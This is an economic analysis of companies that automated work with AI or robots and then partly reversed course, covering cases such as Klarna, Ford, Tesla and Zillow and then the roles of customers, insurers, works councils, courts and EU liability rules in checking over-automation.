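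The bank reversed the decision within weeks, so the staff were still there. They could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. The bank continued to expand its use of AI and to cut jobs. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that the bank is extending a system that directs customers to the right support. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) gives the union's count of more than 1,000 jobs cut in 2026, many of them in technology. The bank says that over 500 of the people affected moved into other roles.

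Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took automation much further before it changed course. In early 2024 it introduced a customer service assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. According to Gizmodo, Klarna claimed that the assistant handled two thirds of customer conversations within a month and did the work of 700 agents. The company stopped hiring for more than a year, and its headcount fell from 3,800 to 2,000 as people left. Sequoia Capital, a Klarna investor, said in its podcast summary *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that the assistant gave better results than the earlier all-human service.

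In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost and ended up with lower quality. He gave no figures for the decline. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites a test by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found that the bot recited the company's documents without inventing answers and quickly passed him to a person. This suggests that the bot answered easy questions accurately but was little use on hard ones.

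Klarna's rollback was also small, beginning with a pilot of two freelance agents. The company kept its policy of not replacing employees who left and described itself as "very much still AI-first". It planned for the new agents to eventually replace its existing outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. So people had been answering Klarna's customers all along, and much of the change was in who employed them. In November 2026 a spokesperson told Hong that people handle "complex, sensitive cases" and that Klarna had hired a small number of skilled agents to find out where they help customers most.

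### Orders at the drive-through

McDonald's tested AI order-taking at its drive-throughs for three years and ended the test in 2024. Ivanova recalls that the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets.

Such stories are weak evidence of how often the system failed. Suppose 100 restaurants each take 500 drive-through orders a day. A system that gets 99% of them right still makes 500 mistakes a day, and one filmed by a customer is enough for a story. The restaurant needs the system to save more staff time than its mistakes take to correct, and a person at the window has to correct them while other cars wait.

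McDonald's tested voice ordering with IBM for three years at roughly 100 restaurants, fewer than 1% of its US total, and said afterwards that it still expected to use the technology one day. In Tewari's model of AI adoption, ending a trial of that size is the right choice when a system is not yet good enough. Because the trial was small, the other 99% of McDonald's US restaurants avoided the system's errors.

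### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford relied more and more on automated systems to find quality problems, and its managers expected that giving AI the company's design requirements would lead to good cars. Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, said they had believed this "mistakenly", according to Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. The mistake took years to show. Over three years, Ford added about 350 experienced engineers, whom it calls "gray beards", by rehiring former employees, recruiting from suppliers and other carmakers, and promoting from within.

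According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality* (2026), Poon said experienced people had left before they could pass their knowledge on to the systems. The software could compare a design with the written requirements, but these left out much of what the engineers knew about how parts fail.

It is less clear that AI had pushed these engineers out. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the lost expertise to a 2019 restructuring, which Ford's chief executive at the time presented as a way to reduce bureaucracy. Poon was vague about why people left. The hiring began around 2023, although some reports, including Hong's, date it to June 2026, when Ford announced it. Few companies had put generative AI to serious use around 2023, so older kinds of automation probably account for much of the disappointment.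 Ford seems to have lost experts for other reasons and then overestimated how well software could do their work.

Carscoops reports that defects in the redesigned Super Duty truck cost Ford $1 billion in 2023, about four years after the 2019 cuts, as it slowed production and inspected finished trucks by hand. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. A carmaker that cuts an engineer saves the salary immediately, but customers discover the flaws that engineer would have caught only once the cars are on the road. If each of the 350 engineers costs $200,000 a year, they cost $70 million in total and would pay for themselves by reducing a $4.8 billion recall bill by about 1.5%.

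Ford credits the engineers with much of its recent success. In June 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new cars by the research company J.D. Power, up from tenth a year earlier. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than in 2025. But Ford (2026) also lists other changes, namely the replacement of about two thirds of senior leaders in its industrial operations, a merger of its engineering, manufacturing and supply-chain teams, and earlier work with suppliers. Its largest improvement came in infotainment, thanks to better software. J.D. Power's *Porsche Ranks Highest Overall in Initial Quality* (2026) reports that other carmakers improved too. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership. By late June Ford had issued 51 recalls in 2026, more than twice as many as any other carmaker in the US. Its managers say that recalls lag behind quality,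 which is plausible because many concern older cars, but it is too early to tell from the ranking whether the new cars will last.

Ford restored human review while expanding its use of AI. Smartphone cameras at 33 plants check hoses and electrical connections and alert a worker, who makes the correction. Ford has added more than 100,000 automated software tests, and the experienced engineers have reprogrammed some of the AI tools that had disappointed the company. They also run weekly reviews of new designs, and one team found a fault in a manual tailgate for the Explorer during early testing. Ford told Rogelberg that AI is very important to its quality gains "in tandem with deep technical expertise".

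### Too many robots at General Motors and Tesla

Carmakers had made similar mistakes with robots. In the 1980s General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment, partly because it hoped robots would close the cost gap with Japanese rivals. At its Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985, robots sprayed paint on one another instead of the cars, and output stayed well below plan. Industrial robots then mostly repeated fixed movements, so a car body slightly out of position could spoil the work. GM cancelled many robot orders in 1986.

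A joint venture between GM and Toyota in Fremont, California, showed what GM could have done instead. It used fairly ordinary machinery and employed many workers from a GM plant that had closed on the same site. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that this factory needed 19 hours to assemble a car in 1987, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and had about a third as many defects. Framingham was an old plant rather than one of GM's highly automated ones, so the comparison does not prove that the robots did harm, but it does suggest that GM could have gained more, for less money, by reorganising the work. Robots did become standard in car factories for welding and painting, where each car needs almost the same movements.

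Tesla bought the Fremont factory in 2010 and repeated part of the experiment there. It planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, and automated much of the final assembly, in which workers at other carmakers fit parts such as seats and wiring. It built fewer than 2,500 in the entire last quarter of that year. One robot was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs but often failed to pick them up, and Tesla then found that the cars did not need the mats. Because it had missed its public targets, the company removed a complicated network of conveyors, hired more people and set up an extra assembly line in a tent, all within a year of starting production. Elon Musk, the chief executive, called the excessive automation his own mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June 2018.

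Tesla told shareholders that some of the manual work was temporary and that it would eventually return to full automation. If so, it had automated too early. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought the plan would lose money even if the robots worked. They estimated that automating half of final assembly would save $50 of labour per car after paying the engineers needed to look after the robots. The equipment added about $4,000 in cost for each car the plant could build in a year, or more than $550 per car over seven years. On those figures, Tesla had automated well beyond the marginal task.

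### How much of Zillow's failure was the algorithm's

Zillow, a US property website, used an algorithm to help decide what to pay for houses that it then repaired and resold. It started this business in 2018, announced in November 2021 that it would close it, and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In the quarter before the announcement, it had bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and written down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

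Forecasting was part of the problem, since price growth slowed in the summer of 2021 while Zillow's offers still reflected the boom. But the Wall Street Journal reported that managers, anxious to catch up with their rival Opendoor, had deliberately raised the algorithm's offers and restricted the pricing experts who used to adjust them. Zillow also bought more homes than it could find builders to repair, so it was left holding them as the market cooled. Opendoor used algorithms too and faced the same slowdown, yet that quarter it sold homes for more than they had cost to buy and repair. Much of Zillow's loss in 2021 therefore came from how its managers used the algorithm. But better management would not have made the business safe, since Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when interest rates rose and the market weakened.

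Buying houses is also hard for any algorithm because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose an algorithm values 100 identical houses, each worth $400,000. Half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so it is right on average. If 80% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company buys 40 houses at $420,000 and 10 at $380,000. It pays an average of $412,000, or 3% too much, enough to wipe out a thin margin. An expert who stopped half of the high offers would reduce the excess to about 1.7%. When Zillow limited its experts, it removed a check on the errors that cost the most.

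Zillow still publishes its automated estimates of house prices. An error of 5% does little harm when a homeowner is only curious.

### Handovers that lasted

IBM has kept AskHR, its internal assistant for personnel questions, although Information Age lists the company among those that rehired people after replacing them with AI. According to Illingworth, AskHR answers 94% of employees' questions to the personnel department without involving a person. Chief executive Arvind Krishna told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that AI had replaced a couple of hundred personnel staff while IBM's total employment had grown. In February 2026, IBM announced a plan to triple entry-level hiring in the US, but the plan covers the whole company and does not restore the jobs that AskHR took over.

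The 94% figure comes from IBM, which sells such systems, and the assistant may have answered some of those questions incorrectly. Still, the task suits automation because most questions have an answer in a written policy, and an employee who gets a poor reply can ask again.

The other 6% of questions can still take up a lot of time. If each takes ten times as long as an ordinary question, 100 questions used to take 94 + 60 = 154 units of work, and the assistant removes only 94 of those units, or 61%. A firm that cut 94% of its staff because the AI handled 94% of the questions would leave the remaining 6% of staff to do 39% of the work. The same reasoning applies to any customer service bot that takes the easy cases first, including Klarna's.

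AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, made a much larger handover to machines, and it was permanent. Telephone operators once made up more than half of its workforce. AT&T began replacing them with mechanical switches in the late 1910s, about three decades after the technology was invented, and finished in the late 1970s. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross attribute the delay to the many other parts of the business that depended on how operators connected calls, all of which AT&T also had to change. A telephone number specifies exactly which connection a machine must make, and callers notice a wrong connection immediately. Ford's engineers, by contrast, relied on unwritten knowledge, and nobody could see their successes.

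### Which reversals become public

The known cases may exaggerate both how often automation fails and how much rehiring helps, because each became public for a particular reason. A union publicised the Commonwealth Bank's mistake. Ford described its own at a press call about its quality ranking, when it had good news to report. A carmaker that rehired its engineers but stayed in tenth place would have had little reason to hold such a call.

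Many firms have good reason not to publicize a reversal. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, the testing company behind one of the rehiring surveys, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, which makes a reversal embarrassing. Successful automation also gets little attention, because nothing newsworthy happens. Suppose 1,000 firms hand work to AI and 100 of the attempts fail. If the press reports one in ten of the failures and one in 300 of the successes, readers see ten failures and three successes, so more than three quarters of the stories describe failure even though 90% of the attempts worked.

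Many uses of AI cannot lead to rehiring because they did not lead to staff cuts. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites a Gartner survey from October 2025 in which only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI. The cases are therefore better evidence of how automation fails than of how often it fails, and surveys of rehiring do not yet establish the frequency.

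### Buying back lost skills

Ford could not simply undo its mistake, because the employees had left and some of their knowledge had gone with them. Betsy Summers of Forrester told Bussewitz that employees do much useful work outside their job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. A firm that automates a process without identifying such work learns of it only when it stops. Brooks Holtom, a management professor, said companies often fail to find out where people add value in a process before automating it.

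*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how excessive automation could cause a lasting loss of ability. AI produces plausible work, so managers conclude that it has replaced the underlying skill and hire fewer people. Experienced staff leave, and fewer juniors learn from them. Output looks normal until something unusual breaks and too few people understand the system well enough to repair it. Rohde calls the accumulated loss "capability debt".

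Rohde makes a conceptual argument and does not estimate the size of the loss. Part of the support comes from METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers, but newer tools have weakened that evidence. The Ford case fits the argument better, though Ford's experts may have left for reasons unrelated to AI.

The three recent rollbacks suggest that automation gets harder to reverse with time. The Commonwealth Bank needed only to apologise, because its staff had not yet left. Klarna still had outsourced agents. Ford took three years to assemble its team of experts, and could do so only because suppliers and other carmakers had kept employing such people. If every carmaker had cut its experts at once, Ford would have found fewer to hire and paid more for them. A firm that stops training juniors therefore makes it harder for rivals that might later have hired them to find experienced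 staff, and is unlikely to take this into account.

The shortage can also appear long after the decision that caused it. Suppose an industry needs 350 specialists, who each take 20 years to train and then work for 10, so it needs 35 new ones a year. If firms hire no juniors for five years, 175 specialists, half the total, will be missing two decades later, and firms cannot replace them quickly by raising pay.

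At the present pace of progress, AI may well be able to do the specialists' work by then, in which case the juniors would have spent years learning a skill that nobody needed. Training insures the firm against the chance that this does not happen. If keeping a training programme for ten years costs a firm $5 million a year, and having no experts at the end would cost it $200 million, the programme is worth keeping if there is more than a 25% chance that the firm will still need experts. A firm that expects to need people to check its AI should put that chance higher.

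### Which mistake each firm made

| Case | Time before the change | What prompted it | What stayed automated | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | About a month | Rising calls and a union | Voice bot | Premature job cuts |
| Klarna | Just over a year | Chief executive's concern about quality | Routine chats | Excessive for the firm on hard cases |
| McDonald's | Three years | Company's review of a trial | Nothing from the trial | Perhaps none |
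| Ford | About four years | Defects and recalls | Camera checks and software tests | Excessive for the firm, with too little expert review |
| General Motors | Several years | High costs and low output | Welding and painting | Premature, and too costly |
| Tesla | Under a year | Missed production targets | Welding and painting | Excessive for the firm in final assembly |
| Zillow | Three and a half years | Losses on houses | Published price estimates | Excessive delegation for the firm |

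Illingworth argues that Ford, IBM and the Commonwealth Bank all found that the technology could do the work, and that their only mistake was failing to account for what people had been contributing. This fairly describes a firm that automates its call centre without planning for the hard cases. But it overstates what Ford's early systems could do, since by the company's own account they did not deliver the quality it wanted. It also omits the Commonwealth Bank's simplest error, which was to misjudge how many customers would call.

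Whether automation was excessive or only premature depends on how the technology and its cost later change. If AI becomes able to handle Klarna's sensitive cases at an acceptable cost, the company's mistake in 2024 will have been to automate too early. If Bernstein's figures were right, better robots would not make Tesla's plan worthwhile unless they were also much cheaper.

None of the seven cases clearly shows automation that was excessive for society but profitable for the firm. Firms usually reverse automation because it costs them money, so a list of reversals is unlikely to include such a case. The insurer in the claims office, for example, profited from automation that harmed outsiders, so it would have had no reason to reverse that decision. The Commonwealth Bank comes closest, since its staff and their union forced it to reconsider, but it also needed those 45 people to answer the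 phones.

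## Customers, insurers, workers and internal rules as checks

Few private parties can reliably stop a firm from automating too much or too early, because to do so they must bear the loss from errors, see the errors in time and be able to stop the handover. The Commonwealth Bank restored 45 jobs within weeks because a union objected, whereas Ford took years to respond to its quality problems.

| Party | Bears the loss? | Sees errors in time? | Can stop the handover? | Documented effect |
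|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firms | No, they may gain customers | Rarely | No, they can only make it costly | Indirect evidence only |
| Customers | Partly | Often only after the harm | Only by leaving or complaining | Lower ratings |
| Liability insurers | If the policy covers AI | If they test the system | By raising prices or refusing cover | None so far |
| Workers | They lose jobs, but not customers' money | Often before anyone else | In some countries, for a time | Court-ordered suspensions and one reversal |
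| The firm's managers | Partly | If they measure errors | Yes | Measured benefits for some rules |

### What competition punishes and rewards

In the claims office, an AI with an 8% error rate costs the firm $9 a case, compared with $8 for staff. A rival that keeps its staff can charge less, so the firm loses either profit or customers. At a 4% error rate, the AI costs the firm $5 a case, and the firm can undercut its rival by up to $3. Yet the AI still costs society $11 a case, compared with $10 for a person, when we count the harm to outsiders and value the worker's time at $5 rather than the $6 the firm pays. Competition then rewards the firm for a choice that harms outsiders and pressures its rival to copy it.

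Competition could work better if the people harmed were the firm's own customers. If each error did $150 of harm, the AI's errors would cost customers an average of $6 a case and a person's errors would cost them $3. Customers who knew both error rates would want a $3 discount to accept the AI, which is the firm's entire saving from using it. But a household that makes one claim every ten years would meet an AI error about once in 250 years, so it cannot learn the error rate from experience. A driver who claims against someone else's insurer is not that insurer's customer, so cannot take business away from it.

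Even a mistake that hurts only the firm can last for years. If one policy in ten leads to a claim each year, wasting a dollar per claim adds ten cents to the annual cost of a policy, and few customers would switch insurers over that.

*AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*, from SHRM, a US association of personnel managers, offers some indirect evidence that firms take more care when customers can leave. Consumers reported the largest improvements in satisfaction and trust in industries where they can easily switch brands, such as fast food and online retail, and slower improvement at universities and public utilities. But the survey measured consumers' whole experience, and these industries differ in many other ways.

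### Whether customers object to AI

Many customers say they dislike AI service. In a December 2023 survey by Gartner (2024), 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53% said they would consider switching to a competitor if a company was going to use it. A survey of 3,566 customers in early 2026 used different questions and had more mixed results. Half found their interactions easier when companies used generative AI, but 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person (Gartner, 2026). Gartner also reports that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

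People's spending suggests a weaker preference for human work. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports experiments in which people bought computer games designed either by an AI alone or by people working with an AI. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance, so there was no sign that buyers would pay extra for human involvement. They might feel differently about insurance, because a wrongly refused claim can cost thousands of dollars, whereas a bad game only wastes a minute.

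*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared an AI sales agent with human staff on 20 websites that randomly assigned visitors to one or the other. The agent told visitors it was an AI and could pass them to a person on request, an option that most people in Gartner's survey considered essential. Among visitors who started a conversation, 11.26% of those who talked to the AI and 11.20% of those who talked to staff went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

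Tannenbaum cites an older experiment with a very different result. In a 2019 study of loan renewals, Luo and others found that telling customers at the start that they were dealing with a bot cut purchases by about 80%. The results may differ because customers have since become used to AI, because AI has become better at selling, or because people are more cautious about loans than about sofas and hotel rooms.

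Customers can also complain, but complaints are a poor measure of errors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024, in which an AI handled standard customer service chats while human workers supervised it. Customers rated these chats 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale than similar chats in the comparison group. Yet they were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem within a week, so the AI seems to have resolved problems about as often as people did. A firm that looked only at ratings would have overestimated the AI's errors. Ratings can also miss errors, since a customer may give five stars to a polite answer that later proves wrong.

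On this evidence, customers react more to poor service than to AI itself. But the studies measured purchases and ratings over a few weeks or months, and did not count how many customers left permanently after an AI made a mistake.

### Insurance against AI errors

Firms buy liability insurance to cover compensation they may owe to people they harm. Liability insurers therefore have a financial interest in how their clients use AI.

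In principle, the price of cover could correct the claims office's choice. Suppose the office has to pay $150 in compensation for each error and insures itself against this. Leaving aside the liability insurer's overheads, a premium that reflects the error rate would change the office's costs as follows:

| Arrangement | Error rate after review | Cost before premium | Premium | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
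| Person alone | 2% | $8 | $3 | $11 |
| AI without review | 4% | $5 | $6 | $11 |
| AI with a reviewer who catches half the errors | 2% | $5 | $3 | $8 |

The premium gives the office its only reason to prefer the reviewed AI to the unreviewed one, because review now saves $3 a case. A premium based only on the firm's revenue would not have this effect, because it would be the same under all three arrangements. Refusing cover could work as well as an accurate price, since the office would then pay the $150 itself, but only if the office knows it lacks cover and is able to pay.

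Many liability policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover AI errors. Insurers call this silent cover, and some have begun to end it. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording in the US, produced optional exclusions after insurers asked for a way to exclude generative AI, and these took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the broadest of them removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

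These exclusions would hardly affect the claims office, because a wrongly refused claim mostly causes financial loss. A greater risk to the office would be an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for several other kinds of policy, including those that cover professional mistakes. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI, and even from a firm's failure to notice that someone else's material came from an AI.

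Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, identified 14 products that expressly cover some AI risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against AI models performing worse as conditions change. In April 2025, Armilla launched cover for AI errors, including false statements, with backing from the Lloyd's of London market. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, which may describe broader cover than the contracts provide.

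Neither insurance prices nor exclusions have yet had a documented effect on what firms delegate to AI. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were using them. An exclusion also cannot make a firm more careful if the firm has not noticed it, and many may not have. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that most brokers' clients have not checked their policies for AI exclusions. Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers price AI risks, makes a similar point in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*.

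*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of worries about errors. In another survey, more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. Fear of loss seems to restrain firms, but respondents to the first survey were not asked whether they had slowed down because they lacked insurance. If they had, better cover could lead firms to delegate more to AI. That would be good where firms have been too cautious, but bad if their premiums do not reflect their error rates.

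Liability insurers may also know too little about their clients' AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Past claims are a poor guide because AI changes so quickly, so they recommend that insurers test a client's system before setting a price. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance. Insurance that makes firms more careful with AI is still a proposal, but there are encouraging precedents in other fields. US insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, and pooled records of malpractice claims later helped doctors reduce deaths.

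### Works councils and unions

Workers often see an AI's errors first because they handle the cases it gets wrong. If the AI threatens their jobs, they also have a strong reason to speak up, but it leads them to oppose good automation as well as bad. They do not bear the losses of customers or outsiders.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them to their employer. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains that the employer must tell the council about a planned AI system early, consult it about the effects on staff, and pay for an expert if the council needs one to assess the system. The employer also needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation committee, on some matters, including rules on how staff use AI, effects on health and safety, and any system capable of monitoring employees. The council can ask a court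 to halt a system introduced without this agreement.

German councils therefore have more power over AI that monitors workers than over AI that replaces them. If a new system leads to large job cuts, the council can insist on a plan to compensate those affected, but it cannot force the employer to keep the jobs. The two kinds of AI overlap. A claims system that records every correction a handler makes could also monitor the handler, which would give the council a say over its introduction. The German government plans reforms to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI.

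French courts have ordered companies to stop using AI tools until they consult their works councils. L&E Global's *France* (2025) reports that a court in Créteil suspended a trade-press company's AI writing tools on this basis in July 2025. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal made a similar order against a specialist media company, possibly the same one, whose tools included an editorial assistant that transcribed recordings, rephrased text and suggested headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that the court required consultation even though AI was already common elsewhere and some employees had been using it on their own initiative.

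The council's opinion is only advisory, so a French employer can go ahead after the consultation. The delay may still be useful if rehiring staff later would be expensive and the firm uses the time to measure the AI's error rate. If the consultation covers only working conditions and nobody tests the AI, the firm forgoes some savings without learning anything about the AI's errors.

Employees elsewhere often depend on a union or on the employer's goodwill. The Commonwealth Bank's union succeeded because it could show that calls were rising, but many workforces would struggle to obtain such evidence. Stan reports that a revised European Union directive will require consultation before AI-related job cuts and enforce this with financial penalties, while US companies' measures remain voluntary.

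### Rules inside the firm

Managers can stop a firm from delegating decisions to AI more easily than anyone outside it, and some expect to delegate a great deal. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of chief executives and other business leaders. About a third expected autonomous AI only to help people make decisions, and another 27% expected it to decide with little or no human involvement. These are expectations, and respondents might have been thinking only of minor decisions.

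A cautious firm can begin with parallel running, in which the AI and the staff handle the same cases but only the staff's decisions take effect. In the claims office, a trial of 500 cases would cost $500 in AI fees. It should reveal about 20 AI errors if the AI's true error rate is 4% and about 40 if it is 8%, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. An experienced handler would have to settle disagreements between the AI and the staff, and the trial would miss any mistake that both made. This recommendation is based on arithmetic, not on a study of firms that tried it.

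In a staged rollout, the firm gives the AI a small share of the work and expands that share only if the results are good enough. Alibaba's trial was a careful example. The company considered fewer than 10% of its chats suitable for the AI, and it detected the fall in ratings by comparing 302 workers who had the system with 345 who did not. But it extended the system to all workers the day after the trial ended, which left almost no time to act on the findings. A staged rollout can restrain a firm only if the firm waits for the results and has decided beforehand what would make it stop.

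Alibaba also kept workers who could take over from the AI, and they stepped in on 65% of the chats it started under their supervision. When a problem was beyond the AI's abilities, customers passed to a worker were about as satisfied as those served by a person from the start, though the chat took 19% longer. When the monitoring software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.928 points lower than in similar chats that a person had handled throughout. Workers also put less effort into these chats.

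Part of that gap probably reflects differences between customers. Wang and colleagues matched the chats on characteristics such as the type of problem, but some frustrated customers would have given a person a low rating too. The fall was smaller, at 0.524 points, when workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier in the chat. Retained staff can therefore fix much of what an AI gets wrong, and probably do so better when they don't have to wait for an alarm.

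Firms can also limit the value of the decisions an AI makes alone, as they do for junior employees. If a claims office lets its AI settle claims of up to $1,000, no single overpayment can exceed that amount. The same mistake repeated on 400 claims at $250 each would still cost $100,000, so the office also needs a daily total above which people take over. The limit should apply to the amount claimed, not the amount paid. Otherwise the AI could wrongly refuse a $50,000 claim without breaking the rule. Such limits are sensible, but their effect on AI errors has not yet been tested.

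Firms adopt other rules after an incident. In December 2025, an interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, affected a tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times blamed AI. Amazon says the cause was an employee's mistake in setting access permissions, which could have happened with any tool. It still introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which customers rely on. The rule is useful whichever account is right, because it limits what one engineer can do without a colleague's approval, with or without AI. Amazon has not said how many errors the reviews have caught, and reviewers who approve requests without examining them would catch few.

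In March 2026, news reports suggested that Amazon required senior engineers to approve changes that junior and mid-level staff made with AI. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. It said only one of the recent outages on its shopping site involved AI. In that case, according to the company, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal page. Amazon updated its guidance in response.

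## Courts and regulators as checks

Courts and regulators can make a firm pay for the harm its AI does to outsiders, or prohibit the firm from letting the AI make decisions alone. Liability changes the firm's costs but lets its managers choose whether to delegate, while a prohibition removes that choice no matter how good the AI is.

### Making the firm pay

Suppose the claims office's reviewers catch 40% of the AI's errors instead of half. Counting only its own costs, the insurer pays $5.40 a case with review ($1 for the AI, $2 for the reviewer and $2.40 for the remaining errors) and $5 without it, so it drops the reviewers. If it must also pay outsiders the $150 that each error costs them, its cost rises to $9 a case with review and $11 without, so it keeps the reviewers.

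Liability covers employees' mistakes too, so it can also encourage useful automation. In the earlier example, the insurer narrowly rejected an AI that made errors in only 1% of cases. With full liability, that AI costs $9.75 a case and the employee costs $11, so the insurer would choose the AI.

All this assumes that people recover their losses. In the example with reviewers, the insurer keeps its reviewers only if it pays for more than a sixth of the harm. Few people sue over $150, and some never learn that the firm made an error. If one victim in twenty recovers the loss, liability costs the insurer 30 cents a case without review and 18 cents with it. That 12-cent difference is less than the 40 cents a case the insurer saves by dropping its reviewers.

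A lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth suggests how few victims could end up bringing claims. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the refusals based on its algorithm were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides claims. In principle, a court could make up for missing claims by multiplying the damages, to $3,000 per successful claim if one victim in twenty recovers, but courts usually award only the actual loss.

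Proving a case is also hard because a customer sees only one refusal, while the firm holds the records that would reveal a pattern. In many cases the customer must show that the firm was careless, which is difficult if the AI usually works.

Liability also does little to deter a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets uses an AI that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $10,000. It would not spend $50,000 a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, although society would gain if it did. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the premium fell when the company installed the safeguard.

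### From Air Canada to Workday

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought two tickets, but the airline refused a refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

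Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. A chatbot that saves an airline C$5 per conversation would cover that sum in 163 conversations. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether better-prepared terms would have protected it.

The tribunal handles claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners LLP's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, and its decisions do not bind other courts. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, the rules on companies' liability for AI are unlikely to come from small claims courts. In *Oh Air Canada*, the economist Joshua Gans was surprised that such an embarrassing dispute reached a decision at all. Firms can usually settle such cases, so other firms have few rulings to learn from.

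*Mobley v. Workday*, in a US federal court in California, probably has the widest reach of the later cases. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software, and says the software screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. In May 2025 it allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who could number in the millions.

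The rulings suggest that an AI's supplier may share liability with the firms that delegate decisions to it, though neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. They also help with the problem of small losses, since people who would never sue alone can join a collective case.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even if they were not careless. A firm that sells another company's AI under its own name counts as the manufacturer and cannot exclude this liability by contract.

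The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company does not. Courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows the claim is likely to be right. The company can rebut these presumptions.

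A manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if someone else's mistake contributed to the damage. The developer of a defective AI could not, for example, pay a victim less because a reviewer at the firm using it had been careless.

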